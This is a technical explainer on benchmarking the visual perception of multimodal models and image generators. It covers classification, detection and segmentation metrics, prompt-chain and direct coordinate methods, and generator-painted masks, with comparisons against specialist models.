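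The simplest method is to ask the model, for each class, whether its description fits the image, and to choose the class with the highest probability of "yes". This ranks all the classes, as a specialist classifier does, and never gives an answer outside the list. It needs one query per class, or 200 for each image in a dataset of 200 bird species, and works only if the model's developer makes the probabilities available.

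The second method is a knockout contest. The model chooses the best of five random descriptions, then compares the winner with four new ones in the next round, until every class has been included. For 200 species that takes 50 rounds. The method works through any text interface, but the right description has to win every round from its first appearance onwards, so high accuracy on five-way questions can still become mediocre accuracy over 200 classes. If a model chose correctly in 98% of rounds, and errors were equally likely in each, the right class would survive to the end only about 62% of the time on average. In practice, errors are less likely in most rounds, which contain no close lookalike, and more likely in the round with the sibling species.

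The third method puts all the descriptions into one prompt and asks the model for the number of the best match. This is closed-world classification with longer entries, and it has become feasible because newer models accept much longer prompts.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on five datasets of birds, cars, aircraft, food and dogs. Their approach also changes the models' internal attention weights to give the image more influence, so the question format alone doesn't explain the gain. Earlier work scored these tasks more loosely. According to Atabuzzaman and colleagues, a 2024 method called Finer counted an answer as correct if the class name appeared anywhere in the first 20 pieces of text the model generated.

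The descriptions make it debatable whether the test is zero-shot. The researchers found that existing descriptions, written by language models or taken from the internet, often listed features that the photographs don't show. They wrote new ones with the help of images from the same datasets and kept those images out of the test. The multimodal model receives no training, so the test meets the usual definition of zero-shot. But the model is given descriptions of what distinguishes each class in this particular collection, written by someone who had looked at examples. A model given only the name "crested auklet" doesn't have that information.

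## Segmentation and detection through text answers

ImageNet classification only requires a model to name an object. Detection also requires a box around each object, and semantic segmentation requires a class for every pixel. Both are awkward for a model to express in text.

Most multimodal language models return only text, while image generators can paint a mask. A mask written out pixel by pixel would be far longer than a normal answer, since even a small 640 by 480 photograph has 307,200 pixels, and skipping one pixel would shift all the later ones. The model also receives roughly one vector per patch of the image, which makes exact outlines hard to recover.

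In the nine-task battery, GPT-4V described the regions in words. No formula can compare a description such as "a cat at the far left, a laptop in the middle and a desk below them" with a true mask, because thousands of different outlines fit it.

### Measuring overlap

IoU works for masks as it does for boxes. For semantic segmentation, testers usually pool the pixels of all test images and compute one IoU per class:

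IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + false pixels + missed pixels)

Mean IoU is the average of these values over the classes. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, with a cat covering 1,000 and a desk covering 9,000. A model labels 600 of the cat's pixels correctly, labels the other 400 as desk, and labels 200 desk pixels as cat. The IoU is 600/1,200 = 0.50 for the cat and 8,800/9,400 = 0.94 for the desk, so the mean IoU is 0.72, although 94% of the pixels are correct. A model that labelled the whole picture "desk" would still get 90% of the pixels right, but its mean IoU would be only 0.45, because the cat counts as much as the desk.

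Average precision (AP), the usual metric for detection, also depends on the detector's confidence in each box. Suppose a test set contains three cats, and a detector returns four boxes with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The first and third boxes each overlap a different cat by at least the required IoU, and the other two match none. The scoring program goes through the boxes from most to least confident and records the precision at each correct one. At the first box, one out of one is correct, so the precision is 1. At the third, two out of three are correct, so it is 0.67. The detector misses the third cat, which counts as 0. The AP is the average over the three cats, (1 + 0.67 + 0)/3 = 0.56. COCO's official version smooths the precision values first, which makes hardly any difference here.

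Testers then average AP over the classes. AP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, and AP75 at least 0.75. Plain AP on COCO is the average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so a detector with loose boxes can have a high AP50 and a low AP.

A language model that writes boxes as text usually gives no confidence values. If the four boxes in the example all had the same confidence, the AP could range from 0.28 to 0.67, depending on the order in which the scoring program processed them.

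### Finding a box by elimination

*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (ICLR 2026) breaks each vision task into a chain of classification questions instead of asking for coordinates. The EPFL researchers chose this approach because they found in early trials that many models couldn't write the coordinates of a box but were fairly good at classifying images.

In the first of the detection chain's two stages, the model lists the classes it sees, either from the whole picture or from five overlapping parts of it. Using the parts finds more objects but also adds false ones. For GPT-4o, recall rises from 76% to 88% and precision falls from 98% to 89%. The researchers compared the two options on a small subset and chose the better one for each model.

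The second stage locates each object. A program cuts the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and asks the model whether each cell contains any part of the object. It discards the cells where the answer is no, crops the picture to the remaining cells, and repeats. It starts with a coarse grid to narrow the search quickly, then uses a finer one to trim the edges. When it can remove nothing more, the edges of the remaining picture are the object's bounding box.

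This procedure can't separate two objects of the same class. If a picture contains two sheep, the cells with either sheep get a yes, and the result is one box around both. The researchers therefore used only COCO validation images in which no class appears more than once, about 1,700 in all. These images are easier than COCO as a whole because they exclude the groups of similar objects that make detection hard. DETR, a specialist detector from 2020, scores 58.7 AP on them, while *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) lists 41.5 for a version of DETR on the full 5,000 images.

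*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* includes three controls. The first runs a specialist through the same chain by keeping the grid cells that intersect the specialist's own box. The second is an oracle that answers every grid question correctly, using either the true class names or GPT-4o's. In the third, GPT-4o receives a blank image and a request for plausible objects and coordinates. It lists common things such as people and cars, in sensible relative sizes, but the AP is below 0.01.

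| System | AP50 | AP75 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DETR | 91.3 | 86.2 | 80.2 |
| Co-DETR through the chain | 90.1 | 52.8 | 51.5 |
| DETR | 73.3 | 63.6 | 58.7 |
| DETR through the chain | 72.3 | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| 4M-21 | 59.5 | 51.6 | 47.7 |
| 4M-21 through the chain | 55.5 | 30.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 | 22.2 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.2 | 15.8 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.8 | 15.3 | 18.1 |
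| Qwen2-VL | 35.6 | 12.8 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 31.9 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| Oracle with GPT-4o's class names | 75.4 | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| Oracle with the true class names | 92.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 |

### How much of the gap comes from the chain

Co-DETR, the strongest specialist, scores 80.2 AP on its own, 48 points more than GPT-4o. Through the chain it scores 51.5, which reduces the gap to 20 points. The chain may cause more than half of GPT-4o's deficit, but this comparison alone does not establish that.

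The AP50 results don't support that. At this looser threshold, the chain lowers Co-DETR's score by only about one point, and its lead over GPT-4o falls only from 31 points to 29. The chain makes tight boxes almost impossible for any system, so at strict thresholds it removes an advantage Co-DETR would otherwise have. It has little effect on whether a system finds the object at all, and GPT-4o remains far behind Co-DETR at this.

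The 20-point gap also depends on how fine the grid is. The researchers found that the oracle and the specialists keep improving with finer grids, while GPT-4o improves slightly, then levels off because it starts to misjudge the cells. With a fine enough grid, Co-DETR would presumably approach its unrestricted score and most of the original gap would return. The control rules out the chain as the whole explanation, but it doesn't give a single correct size for the gap.

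The oracle helps show where GPT-4o's errors occur. The chain reaches an AP50 of 92.2 with true class names and correct cells, 75.4 with GPT-4o's class names and correct cells, and 60.6 when GPT-4o supplies both. Errors in naming the objects and in judging the cells therefore lower AP50 by similar amounts, about 17 and 15 points.

Strangely, the oracle's AP is slightly lower than Co-DETR's when both go through the same chain. The oracle keeps every cell that contains any part of the object, so its boxes tend to be a little too large. Where Co-DETR's original box was a little too small, the two errors may cancel out. The researchers caution that the oracle is not a strict upper limit.

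The researchers conclude that multimodal models trail specialists at every task, but one comparison in the table is closer than that suggests. They included 4M-21, a model trained to produce boxes, masks and other visual outputs, as a zero-shot baseline. Through the chain, 4M-21 scores 30.7 AP, slightly below GPT-4o's 31.9.

### Labelling patches and growing a region

For semantic segmentation, the EPFL chain first uses a standard algorithm called SLIC to divide the picture into superpixels, small patches of similar colour and texture. SLIC does this without identifying objects. The model then assigns a class to each patch, and the program gives that class to every pixel in it.

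A patch of an image, such as one showing only brown fur, can be hard to name on its own, so the prompt shows each patch at three scales: a tight crop, a wider crop with some surroundings, and the full image. The model labels the patches in batches, and each prompt includes the model's earlier answers to keep the labels consistent. The researchers ran this chain of prompts on 500 random COCO validation images.

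They tested the three scales by leaving some out, using GPT-4o on 100 images. With all three, mean IoU was 41.7. It fell to 31.3 without the surroundings, and to 25.8 when the prompt only marked the patches on the full image. Leaving out the tight crop lowered the score by less than a point, although details such as the gaps in a bench disappeared from the masks. Such details cover few pixels, so losing them hardly changes mean IoU.

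The third task, grouping, has no list of classes. The tester marks one point, and the system has to find all the pixels of the object there. The chain starts from the superpixel under the point and queries the model about which neighbouring superpixels belong to the same object. It merges those into the region, repeats the query for the new neighbours, and stops when the model identifies no more.

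It isn't always clear which object a point indicates. A point on a cat's ear could mean the ear or the cat. The researchers' prompt uses the possessive as a test, so because people speak of "the cat's ear", the object is the cat. The researchers report that this often helps but doesn't always work.

The table gives mean IoU for both tasks. The specialist is OneFormer for semantic segmentation and SAM, Meta's Segment Anything Model, for grouping.

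| System | Semantic segmentation | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 65.5 | 80.1 |
| Specialist through the chain | 60.6 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.9 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.5 | 44.1 |
| o4-mini | 39.2 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33.6 | 21.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.1 | 41.7 |
| Oracle through the chain | 83.4 | 81.8 |

In semantic segmentation, OneFormer scores only 5 points lower with the chain, which narrows GPT-4o's deficit from 21 points to 16. The oracle reaches 83.4, so the patches follow object outlines closely enough to allow a much higher score than any model gets. Most of GPT-4o's errors must therefore come from giving patches the wrong class.

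Llama handles several images in one prompt badly, so the researchers used a different procedure for it, giving it the full image with one patch marked and no crops. When they tested four models that way on a smaller subset, Llama led with 25.9, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro at 23.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 20.0 and GPT-4o at 19.8. Llama's place in the table may reflect its difficulty with several images more than its ability to label regions.

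The grouping test uses only 100 images. To avoid ambiguous objects, the researchers kept images with an object for which SAM returns nearly the same mask from any starting point. This is a reasonable way to find clear cases, but it also selects images on which SAM, the specialist in the comparison, is stable. SAM's lead over GPT-4o, 13 points even through the chain, is therefore probably somewhat too large.

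The reasoning models o1 and o3 cost too much to run on everything. On 200 detection images, they scored 37.8 and 38.6 AP, effectively tied with GPT-4o at 38.2. GPT-4o scored 6 points higher on this subset than on the full 1,700 images, so small samples like this one are useful only for comparing models on the same images.

### The model or the procedure

The researchers also asked the models to write box coordinates directly. They kept the class names from the first stage and replaced only the grid search.

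| Model | AP50, direct | AP50, chain | AP, direct | AP, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 60.6 | 5.1 | 31.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.0 | 31.7 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.8 | 44.2 | 15.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.1 | 35.6 | 24.4 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.1 | 39.8 | 31.3 | 18.1 |

The chain more than triples GPT-4o's AP50. Drawing rulers along the edges of the image, so that the model could read off positions, didn't help. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL do worse with the chain. In the study's main results, GPT-4o leads Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14 points of AP. If each model uses whichever method suits it better, the lead is 0.6 points, too small to rank them. Much of GPT-4o's apparent advantage in detection therefore comes from the choice of method.

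Direct prompting tests whether a model can give an object's location as coordinates. In the chain, the model only has to recognise a sheep, or part of one, in a crop, and the program that made the crops supplies the location. GPT-4o's 60.6 therefore measures GPT-4o and a search program together. It is evidence that the model recognises fragments of objects fairly reliably, but someone who asks GPT-4o for a box will get results closer to 17.7.

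*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* presents the prompt chains as a way to measure models' vision, not as a practical way to detect objects. They are also expensive. The detection test cost $186 for GPT-4o and $611 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, for which the researchers had to query each cell separately. Using the same chain for every model is still sensible when none of them can write coordinates. Once some of them can, a fair test should report results from both the chain and direct coordinate output.

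### Models that write coordinates

By 2026 most major model families could output bounding boxes as text. *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that the documentation for Gemini, Qwen-VL, Gemma 4, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 describes box output, and that GPT-5.4 and 5.5 return boxes when the prompt asks for pixel coordinates.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of models to give positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the image. In a picture 2,000 pixels wide, one step is 2 pixels. An error of one step is negligible for a large cat, but for an object 10 pixels wide, a box that is one step too far to the side has an IoU of only 0.67.

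Qwen3-VL's training data included COCO and three other public datasets of bounding boxes, which are also used to train specialist detectors. For further images, the developers had an earlier Qwen model propose objects, then used that model and the specialist detector Grounding DINO to draw the boxes. A COCO result for Qwen3-VL is therefore zero-shot only in the weakest sense, that the tester did no further training.

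Its developers tested it on ODinW-13, a set of 13 varied detection datasets, with all of a dataset's classes in the prompt. The largest version scored 48.6 AP. On the same benchmark, *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) lists 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49.7 for a small version of Grounding DINO and 61.0 for its own specialist model, also called SAM 3. The general model therefore roughly matched a detector from 2023 but not the best one from its own year.

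Qwen3-VL's score may be slightly too low because its developers set every confidence to 1.0. A detector can add many doubtful boxes with low confidence. The correct ones raise its AP, and the wrong ones barely lower it because they are ranked last. Without confidence values, doubtful boxes can't be ranked last, so every wrong box can count as much as a right one.

*Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* therefore replaces AP with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the earlier example, two of the four boxes are right and two of the three cats are found, so the precision is 0.50, the recall 0.67 and the F1 0.57. For detectors that give confidence scores, the researchers try every cut-off and report the best F1. Dropping the least confident box in the example raises the F1 to 0.67. Reporting the best F1 favours these detectors somewhat, because in practice nobody can choose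 the cut-off by looking at the correct answers.

The same study introduces Rex-Omni, a multimodal model built for localisation. Its vocabulary has 1,000 special symbols for positions, so a box takes four symbols instead of a long string of digits. Ordinary training treats these symbols like words, so if the answer is 33, position 32 counts as just as wrong as position 900. The model also didn't learn well how many boxes to write, and sometimes repeated a box with slightly shifted corners. The researchers added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded overlap with the true boxes and penalised extra boxes. This raised Rex-Omni's F1 on COCO, averaged over the ten thresholds, from 50.4 to 52.9.

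| System | Type | F1 at IoU 0.5 | F1 at IoU 0.95 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, large version | Specialist, trained on COCO | 75.6 | 25.4 | 62.1 |
| DINO, small version | Specialist, trained on COCO | 68.8 | 21.1 | 55.6 |
| Grounding DINO | Specialist, not trained on COCO | 69.8 | 23.0 | 56.6 |
| Rex-Omni | Multimodal, not trained on COCO | 72.0 | 15.9 | 52.9 |
| SEED1.5-VL | Multimodal, not trained on COCO | 71.3 | 14.3 | 51.4 |
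| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Multimodal, training not reported | 64.0 | 12.6 | 45.7 |

The best multimodal models match or beat most of the specialists at the loose threshold but fall behind all three detectors in the table at the strict one. They find the objects, though they place the edges less exactly.

These scores are not comparable with those from the EPFL chain, because both the metric and the test setup differ. Here the prompts mention only classes that are present in the picture, usually one at a time, and the researchers discard a detector's boxes for any other class, so no system loses points for reporting an absent class. In the EPFL test the models had to name the classes themselves, which lowered GPT-4o's AP by about 9 points. Rex-Omni is also zero-shot only in the sense that it never trained on COCO. It did train on 22 million other images with marked locations.

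### Scores for current models

*GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same average F1 for several models from 2026. It adds results on LVIS, with its many rare classes; Dense200, with crowded scenes; and VisDrone, with drone photographs of tiny objects. The paper's own model, GroundAnything-VLM, has about 4 billion parameters and, like Rex-Omni, was specially trained in localisation.

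| System | COCO | LVIS | Dense200 | VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.8 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 62.8 | 53.3 | 31.2 | 41.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.9 | 47.7 | 51.6 | 30.3 |
| GroundAnything-VLM | 63.7 | 56.6 | 75.6 | 40.7 |
| Grounding DINO | 60.6 | 52.6 | 24.9 | 34.5 |

General models now do better on COCO than a well-known specialist detector, a large change from the EPFL results. This doesn't show that they have overtaken specialists as a group, because the only COCO-trained detectors in this comparison are DETR and the small version of DINO. The large version of DINO scored 62.1 in the Rex-Omni study, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and neither study includes Co-DETR. Grounding DINO's score differs by 4 points between the two studies, so small differences across them mean little. OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-6 Astra was trained on, and the training data may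 well have included COCO's box annotations.

The models differ much more on the crowded scenes than on COCO. GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.7-Max tie on COCO but are 34 points apart on Dense200. Yu and colleagues also ran a test in which a single point anywhere on the object counts as correct. On Dense200, Qwen3.7-Max scores 66.3 with points and 31.2 with boxes, so it apparently finds many of the objects but draws poor boxes around them. GPT-6 Astra scores 86.6 with points.

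Output length is another difficulty in crowded scenes. SEED1.5-VL used about 149 tokens per box on COCO, and more than 5,000 for an average Dense200 image. GroundAnything-VLM needs fewer than 8 per box on COCO because, like Rex-Omni, it has special tokens for positions. *Mixture-of-Thought-Tokens* (2026) has the model produce internal tokens tied to places in the image, and reports COCO results competitive with Rex-Omni's with half the training data.

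Hodan and colleagues tested 17 current models on a harder version of the task, in which a phrase such as "the biggest mug" refers to one or more objects among several. Their 1,400 test images show household and industrial objects, and the true boxes come from exact 3D models of the objects. This avoids a weakness of RefCOCO, the usual benchmark for such phrases, in which an earlier audit found labelling errors of up to 24%. The boxes include the hidden parts of an object, so a model that outlines only what is visible loses points. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 72.6 AP.

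The score of 72.6 AP is not directly comparable to Co-DETR's 80.2 in the EPFL study because the two tests are very different. One asks for the objects that match a phrase, and the other asks for every object in a photograph of an everyday scene. Co-DETR is also at least three years older than Gemini 4 Carbon. Running both models on the same images with the same prompts would show how large the gap is now.

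### Masks, and segmenters used as tools

Bounding-box scores don't measure how well a model can outline an object. A model can write an outline as text by listing the corner points of a polygon. Each corner takes two numbers, so a rough outline of a cat needs far fewer numbers than an outline of a bicycle with its spokes. Holes need an extra convention.

Other models attach a mask decoder, so that the language model selects what to outline and a component trained for segmentation produces the mask. LISA, from 2023, adds a special token to the language model's vocabulary. When the model outputs this token, the corresponding vector goes to a decoder taken from SAM, which generates the mask. GLaMM works in a similar way and places masks within a written description.

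Some general models return masks without a separate segmenter. Carion and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 among them and compare its Flash version with SAM 3, which takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines every match. Their benchmark, SA-Co, also includes phrases for things that are not in the picture. Its main metric multiplies an F1 for the masks on pictures that contain the object by a correlation, between −1 and 1, for deciding whether the object is there. In one run, SAM 3 scored 65.9 on the first and 0.82 on the second, which gives 54.0.

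| System | SA-Co Gold, boxes | SA-Co Gold, masks | LVIS, boxes | LVIS, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 74.0 | 72.8 | not reported | not reported |
| SAM 3 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 40.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.1 | 13.4 |

Gemini's mask scores are only slightly lower than its box scores, so most of its deficit must come from errors in deciding whether the object is present or in finding every instance, rather than from errors in outlining.

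The benchmark suits SAM 3 especially well because the model's training data came from the same annotation pipeline and included millions of phrases, many of them deliberately misleading. In a smaller experiment, adding misleading phrases to the training data raised the presence correlation from 0.44 to 0.68. Gemini is unlikely to have been trained on comparable data. On ODinW-13, SAM 3's lead over a Gemini model is smaller in relative terms, at 61.0 to 33.7. On RF-100VL, which covers specialised image types, the lead is only 15.2 to 11.6 because neither model does well without further training.

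A language model can also call a segmenter as a tool. SAM 3 accepts only short noun phrases, so it can't handle a request like "the thing on the desk that could spill". Carion and colleagues let a multimodal language model turn the request into a phrase such as "coffee mug", check the masks SAM 3 returns, and try other phrases until the result seems right.

On ReasonSeg, a dataset of such indirect requests, the combination scored an average per-image IoU of 74.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model and 63.0 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The best earlier system, a version of LISA trained on ReasonSeg, scored 61.3.

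SAM 3 draws every mask in these combinations, so the scores are not evidence that Gemini or Qwen can outline an object. The 11-point difference between them measures how well each language model interprets the request and judges the masks. How the models compare also depends on the requests. Llama 4 Maverick scores 4 points higher than the small Qwen model on ReasonSeg but 4 points lower on OmniLabel, where the task is to find the objects that fit a written description.

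## Segmentation by drawing the mask

An image generator can paint the mask instead of describing it in text. The painted mask usually has soft edges and uneven colours, so a fixed rule has to assign each pixel a definite label before the mask can be scored.

### Turning the picture into a mask

Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, tested untuned generators this way on a benchmark called ProbeGen. Their standard prompt names the target and adds, "Make the target object pure white and everything else pure black." The model receives the photograph, scaled to 1,024 pixels on its longer side, and returns one picture. A program converts the picture to greyscale, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), counts every pixel above a threshold as part of the object, and computes the IoU with the true mask.

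The threshold comes from a method that Nobuyuki Otsu developed in the 1970s. For each possible threshold, the program splits the pixels into a dark group and a bright group and calculates

separation = w₁ × w₂ × (m₁ − m₂)²

where w₁ and w₂ are the two groups' shares of the pixels and m₁ and m₂ are their average brightnesses. It keeps the threshold with the largest separation. Suppose a model paints the cat at brightness 110 on a background of 20. A fixed threshold of 128 would give an empty mask, but Otsu's method puts the threshold between 20 and 110 and recovers the whole cat.

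The choice of thresholding method made little difference for Google's Nano Banana 2, a strong generator. On 100 images from each of six datasets, it averaged 68.8 with Otsu's method, 68.2 with a fixed threshold of 128 and 68.0 with a fixed threshold of 225. Di and colleagues ran this check only on this model, which follows the black-and-white instruction well, so the choice could matter more for a weaker model.

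Otsu's method also splits almost any picture into brighter and darker parts, much as nearest-neighbour mapping assigns a class to every answer. If a model returns the photograph unchanged, the program still extracts the brighter parts as a mask, which may overlap the target by chance. A score of 20 is therefore weak evidence that a model found the target.

### Two ways to average

Testers combine the IoUs of many images in one of two ways. The per-image average, gIoU, is the mean of the separate values. The pooled ratio, cIoU, adds up all the overlaps and divides by the sum of all the areas covered:

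gIoU = (IoU₁ + IoU₂ + ... + IoUₙ) / n

cIoU = (overlap₁ + ... + overlapₙ) / (area₁ + ... + areaₙ)

Suppose the painted and true masks overlap in 90 of the 100 pixels they cover together in one image, and in 1 of 10 in another. The IoUs are 0.90 and 0.10, so gIoU is 0.50. But cIoU is 91/110, or 0.83, because the large object supplies most of the pixels. (Detection researchers also use "GIoU" for generalised IoU, a different formula.)

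Systems can rank differently on the two measures. On RefCOCO, which uses short descriptions of objects, Nano Banana Pro and one version of SAM 3 guided by a language model both reach a gIoU of 70.7, but their cIoU scores are 63.7 and 69.3, respectively. Nano Banana Pro's errors must be worse in images where the true or painted region is large.

### Untuned generators against specialists

Di and colleagues randomly sampled 500 examples from each benchmark and had each generator produce one image per example. Six of their 11 benchmarks test segmentation, and the table gives gIoU for five of those six. DRAM contains paintings, Manga109 contains Japanese comics, and ReasonSeg contains indirect requests.

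| System | ReasonSeg | DRAM | Manga109 | RefCOCO | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL, 8B | 60.7 | 63.5 | 13.7 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
| SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL, 32B | 62.5 | 63.0 | 18.0 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-SAMTok, trained on RefCOCO and RefCOCOg | 34.3 | 75.5 | 14.5 | 79.4 | 77.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 70.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2 | 81.8 | 55.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
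| GPT-Image-2 | 41.6 | 64.1 | 28.4 | 56.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 25.2 | 49.4 | 13.0 | 30.9 | 32.0 |
| Flux.2-dev | 21.8 | 49.9 | 9.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 21.3 | 33.9 | 13.9 | 22.9 | 23.3 |

Specialist models lead on ordinary photographs with direct descriptions. But on ReasonSeg, Nano Banana 2 is 8 to 10 points ahead of SAM 3 guided by Qwen3-VL. Di and colleagues infer that drawing a mask in one step can work better than having a language model call a segmenter over several steps.

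That inference depends on which language model guides SAM 3. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists 77.0 for SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro on ReasonSeg's validation images, higher than either Nano Banana model. The protocols differ, but in the study by Carion and colleagues, swapping the language model changed SAM 3's ReasonSeg score by 11 points. Nano Banana 2 may lead largely because it interprets the request better than Qwen3-VL does.

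Di and colleagues consider the manga and painting datasets cleaner evidence of generalisation, because masks of comics and paintings can make up only a tiny part of any plausible training set. On manga, Nano Banana 2 scores 55.4 and the best specialist 18.0. On paintings, it leads SAM 3 by about 19 points but Qwen3-VL-SAMTok by only 7.

They conclude that generators are often more robust than specialists on images that don't look like photographs. Their table supports this for Google's models and, on manga, for GPT-Image-2. But Flux.2-dev and Qwen-Edit-2511 score no better than SAM 3 on manga and worse on paintings, so the ability to generate images doesn't by itself explain why the Nano Banana models are robust.

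### Wording and format

Di and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt, which only tells the model to segment the named object, and a longer one that adds a request for sharp boundaries. The table shows gIoU on 100 RefCOCOg images.

| Model | Object only | Colours specified | Colours and sharp edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 74.8 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
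| GPT-Image-2 | 24.6 | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 11.6 | 36.3 | 34.2 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 8.0 | 40.1 | 37.5 |

GPT-Image-2's score more than doubles when the prompt specifies white and black. The new wording can hardly have made the model better at finding objects, so many of its earlier pictures must have been in a form that the decoder couldn't use. For example, a brightness threshold can't recover the mask from a picture of a cat outlined in red, even though a person might accept that picture as correct.

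The absolute scores in this comparison should be read with caution. With the same prompt, GPT-Image-2 scores 52.5 on these 100 images and 37.9 on the 500 in the main test, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Nano Banana 2's scores on the two sets differ by only 6 points. Di and colleagues say the smaller sample doesn't affect relative comparisons, but the gap between the two models is 24 points on one set and 33 on the other.

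The background colour requested in the prompt can affect segmentation accuracy. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) reports that Google's video generator Veo 3 achieves a mean IoU of 0.74 with a green background and 0.66 with a white one. The paper suggests that the reason may be how common green-screen videos are.

### Redrawn scenes and missing masks

Some generators fail on nearly every image. GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-1.5 return output in the right format but redraw the scene, so objects move or change shape. In one example, the designs on a set of bottle caps changed. Di and colleagues therefore left both models out of the segmentation results.

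A small shift in position can greatly lower a mask's IoU. If a model paints a lamp post 10 pixels wide in the right shape but 5 pixels too far to the right, the painted and true masks share 5 pixels in each row and together cover 15, so the IoU is 0.33. No threshold can correct the shift, because the decoder has no information about where the post should be.

The other failure is output in the wrong format. Seedream 4.5 returned stylised or nearly unchanged copies of the photographs instead of masks. Four open models, BAGEL, OmniGen2, Lance and UNO, did the same however the prompt was worded. BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Lance combine image understanding and image generation in one model, but that evidently isn't enough for them to paint a mask on request. They may still recognise the objects, but this test can't show whether they do.

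A model that usually succeeds can still fail on a particular attempt. In *PixelArena*, Liang, Cheng and Yi (2025) gave Gemini 3 Pro Image (also called Nano Banana Pro) a photograph of a face and a picture of a palette with a colour for each facial part. Its worst mask had an F1 of 0.08, although two other attempts at the same face looked reasonable. The model checked its results in its written reasoning but approved masks with obvious mistakes, such as a hand coloured as clothing.

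Because of this variation, testers sometimes let the model try several times and keep the best result. Liang and colleagues report such scores for three and five attempts, and the Veo 3 results above use the best frame from ten. But choosing the best attempt requires the true mask, which a user wouldn't have, so ProbeGen's single attempt is closer to normal use.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether Gemini had memorised the masks, which are available online. When they shuffled the palette, Gemini's F1 rose by about 10% instead of falling. This is good evidence that Gemini didn't copy the published masks with their original colours. It could still have been trained on the outlines of facial parts, which stay the same when the colours change.

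On one face, Gemini scored 0.69 and the specialist model SegFace scored 0.95, although the two masks look very similar. Liang and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better metric. Part of the difference may come from an unclear task, since Gemini tended to colour the whole area around the eyes, while the true masks cover only the eyeballs.

### Tuning a generator to keep to the format

Gabeur and colleagues at Google dealt with the format problem by continuing to train Nano Banana Pro on its original data, with a small share of vision tasks mixed in. The answer to each task was drawn as an image. They call the resulting model Vision Banana. For segmentation, the added data consisted of web images that Google's own models had labelled. It included nothing from the benchmarks' training splits, so Vision Banana is zero-shot with respect to the datasets but not the task.

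To label a whole scene, the prompt lists a colour for every class, and the decoder gives each pixel the class with the nearest colour. This can go wrong at edges. Where a road drawn in red meets a car drawn in blue, a blurred edge pixel may be (128, 0, 128), which is purple. If purple stands for bicycles, the decoder labels a thin line around the car as bicycle.

Separating objects of the same class is harder because nobody knows in advance how many colours the prompt should list, so Vision Banana chooses the colour for each object. A program then groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, deletes specks smaller than 0.02% of the image, removes thin halos along the borders, and joins nearby fragments of the same colour in case something in front has split an object.

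The table compares Vision Banana with the best other systems that Gabeur and colleagues list.

| Benchmark and metric | Vision Banana | Best other system not trained on the benchmark | Best system trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, mean IoU | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 (SegMan-L) |
| RefCOCOg, cIoU | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.8 (X-SAM) |
| ReasonSeg, gIoU | 79.3 (with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.0 (LISA) |
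| SA-Co Gold, combined score | 47.5 (with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 (SAM 3 with Llama 3.2) |

Vision Banana's clearest win is on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 classes, where it beats SAM 3 by 4.7 points. It is still 14 points below SegMan-L, which was trained on Cityscapes. Vision Banana's leads on RefCOCOg and ReasonSeg are too small to rank the systems.

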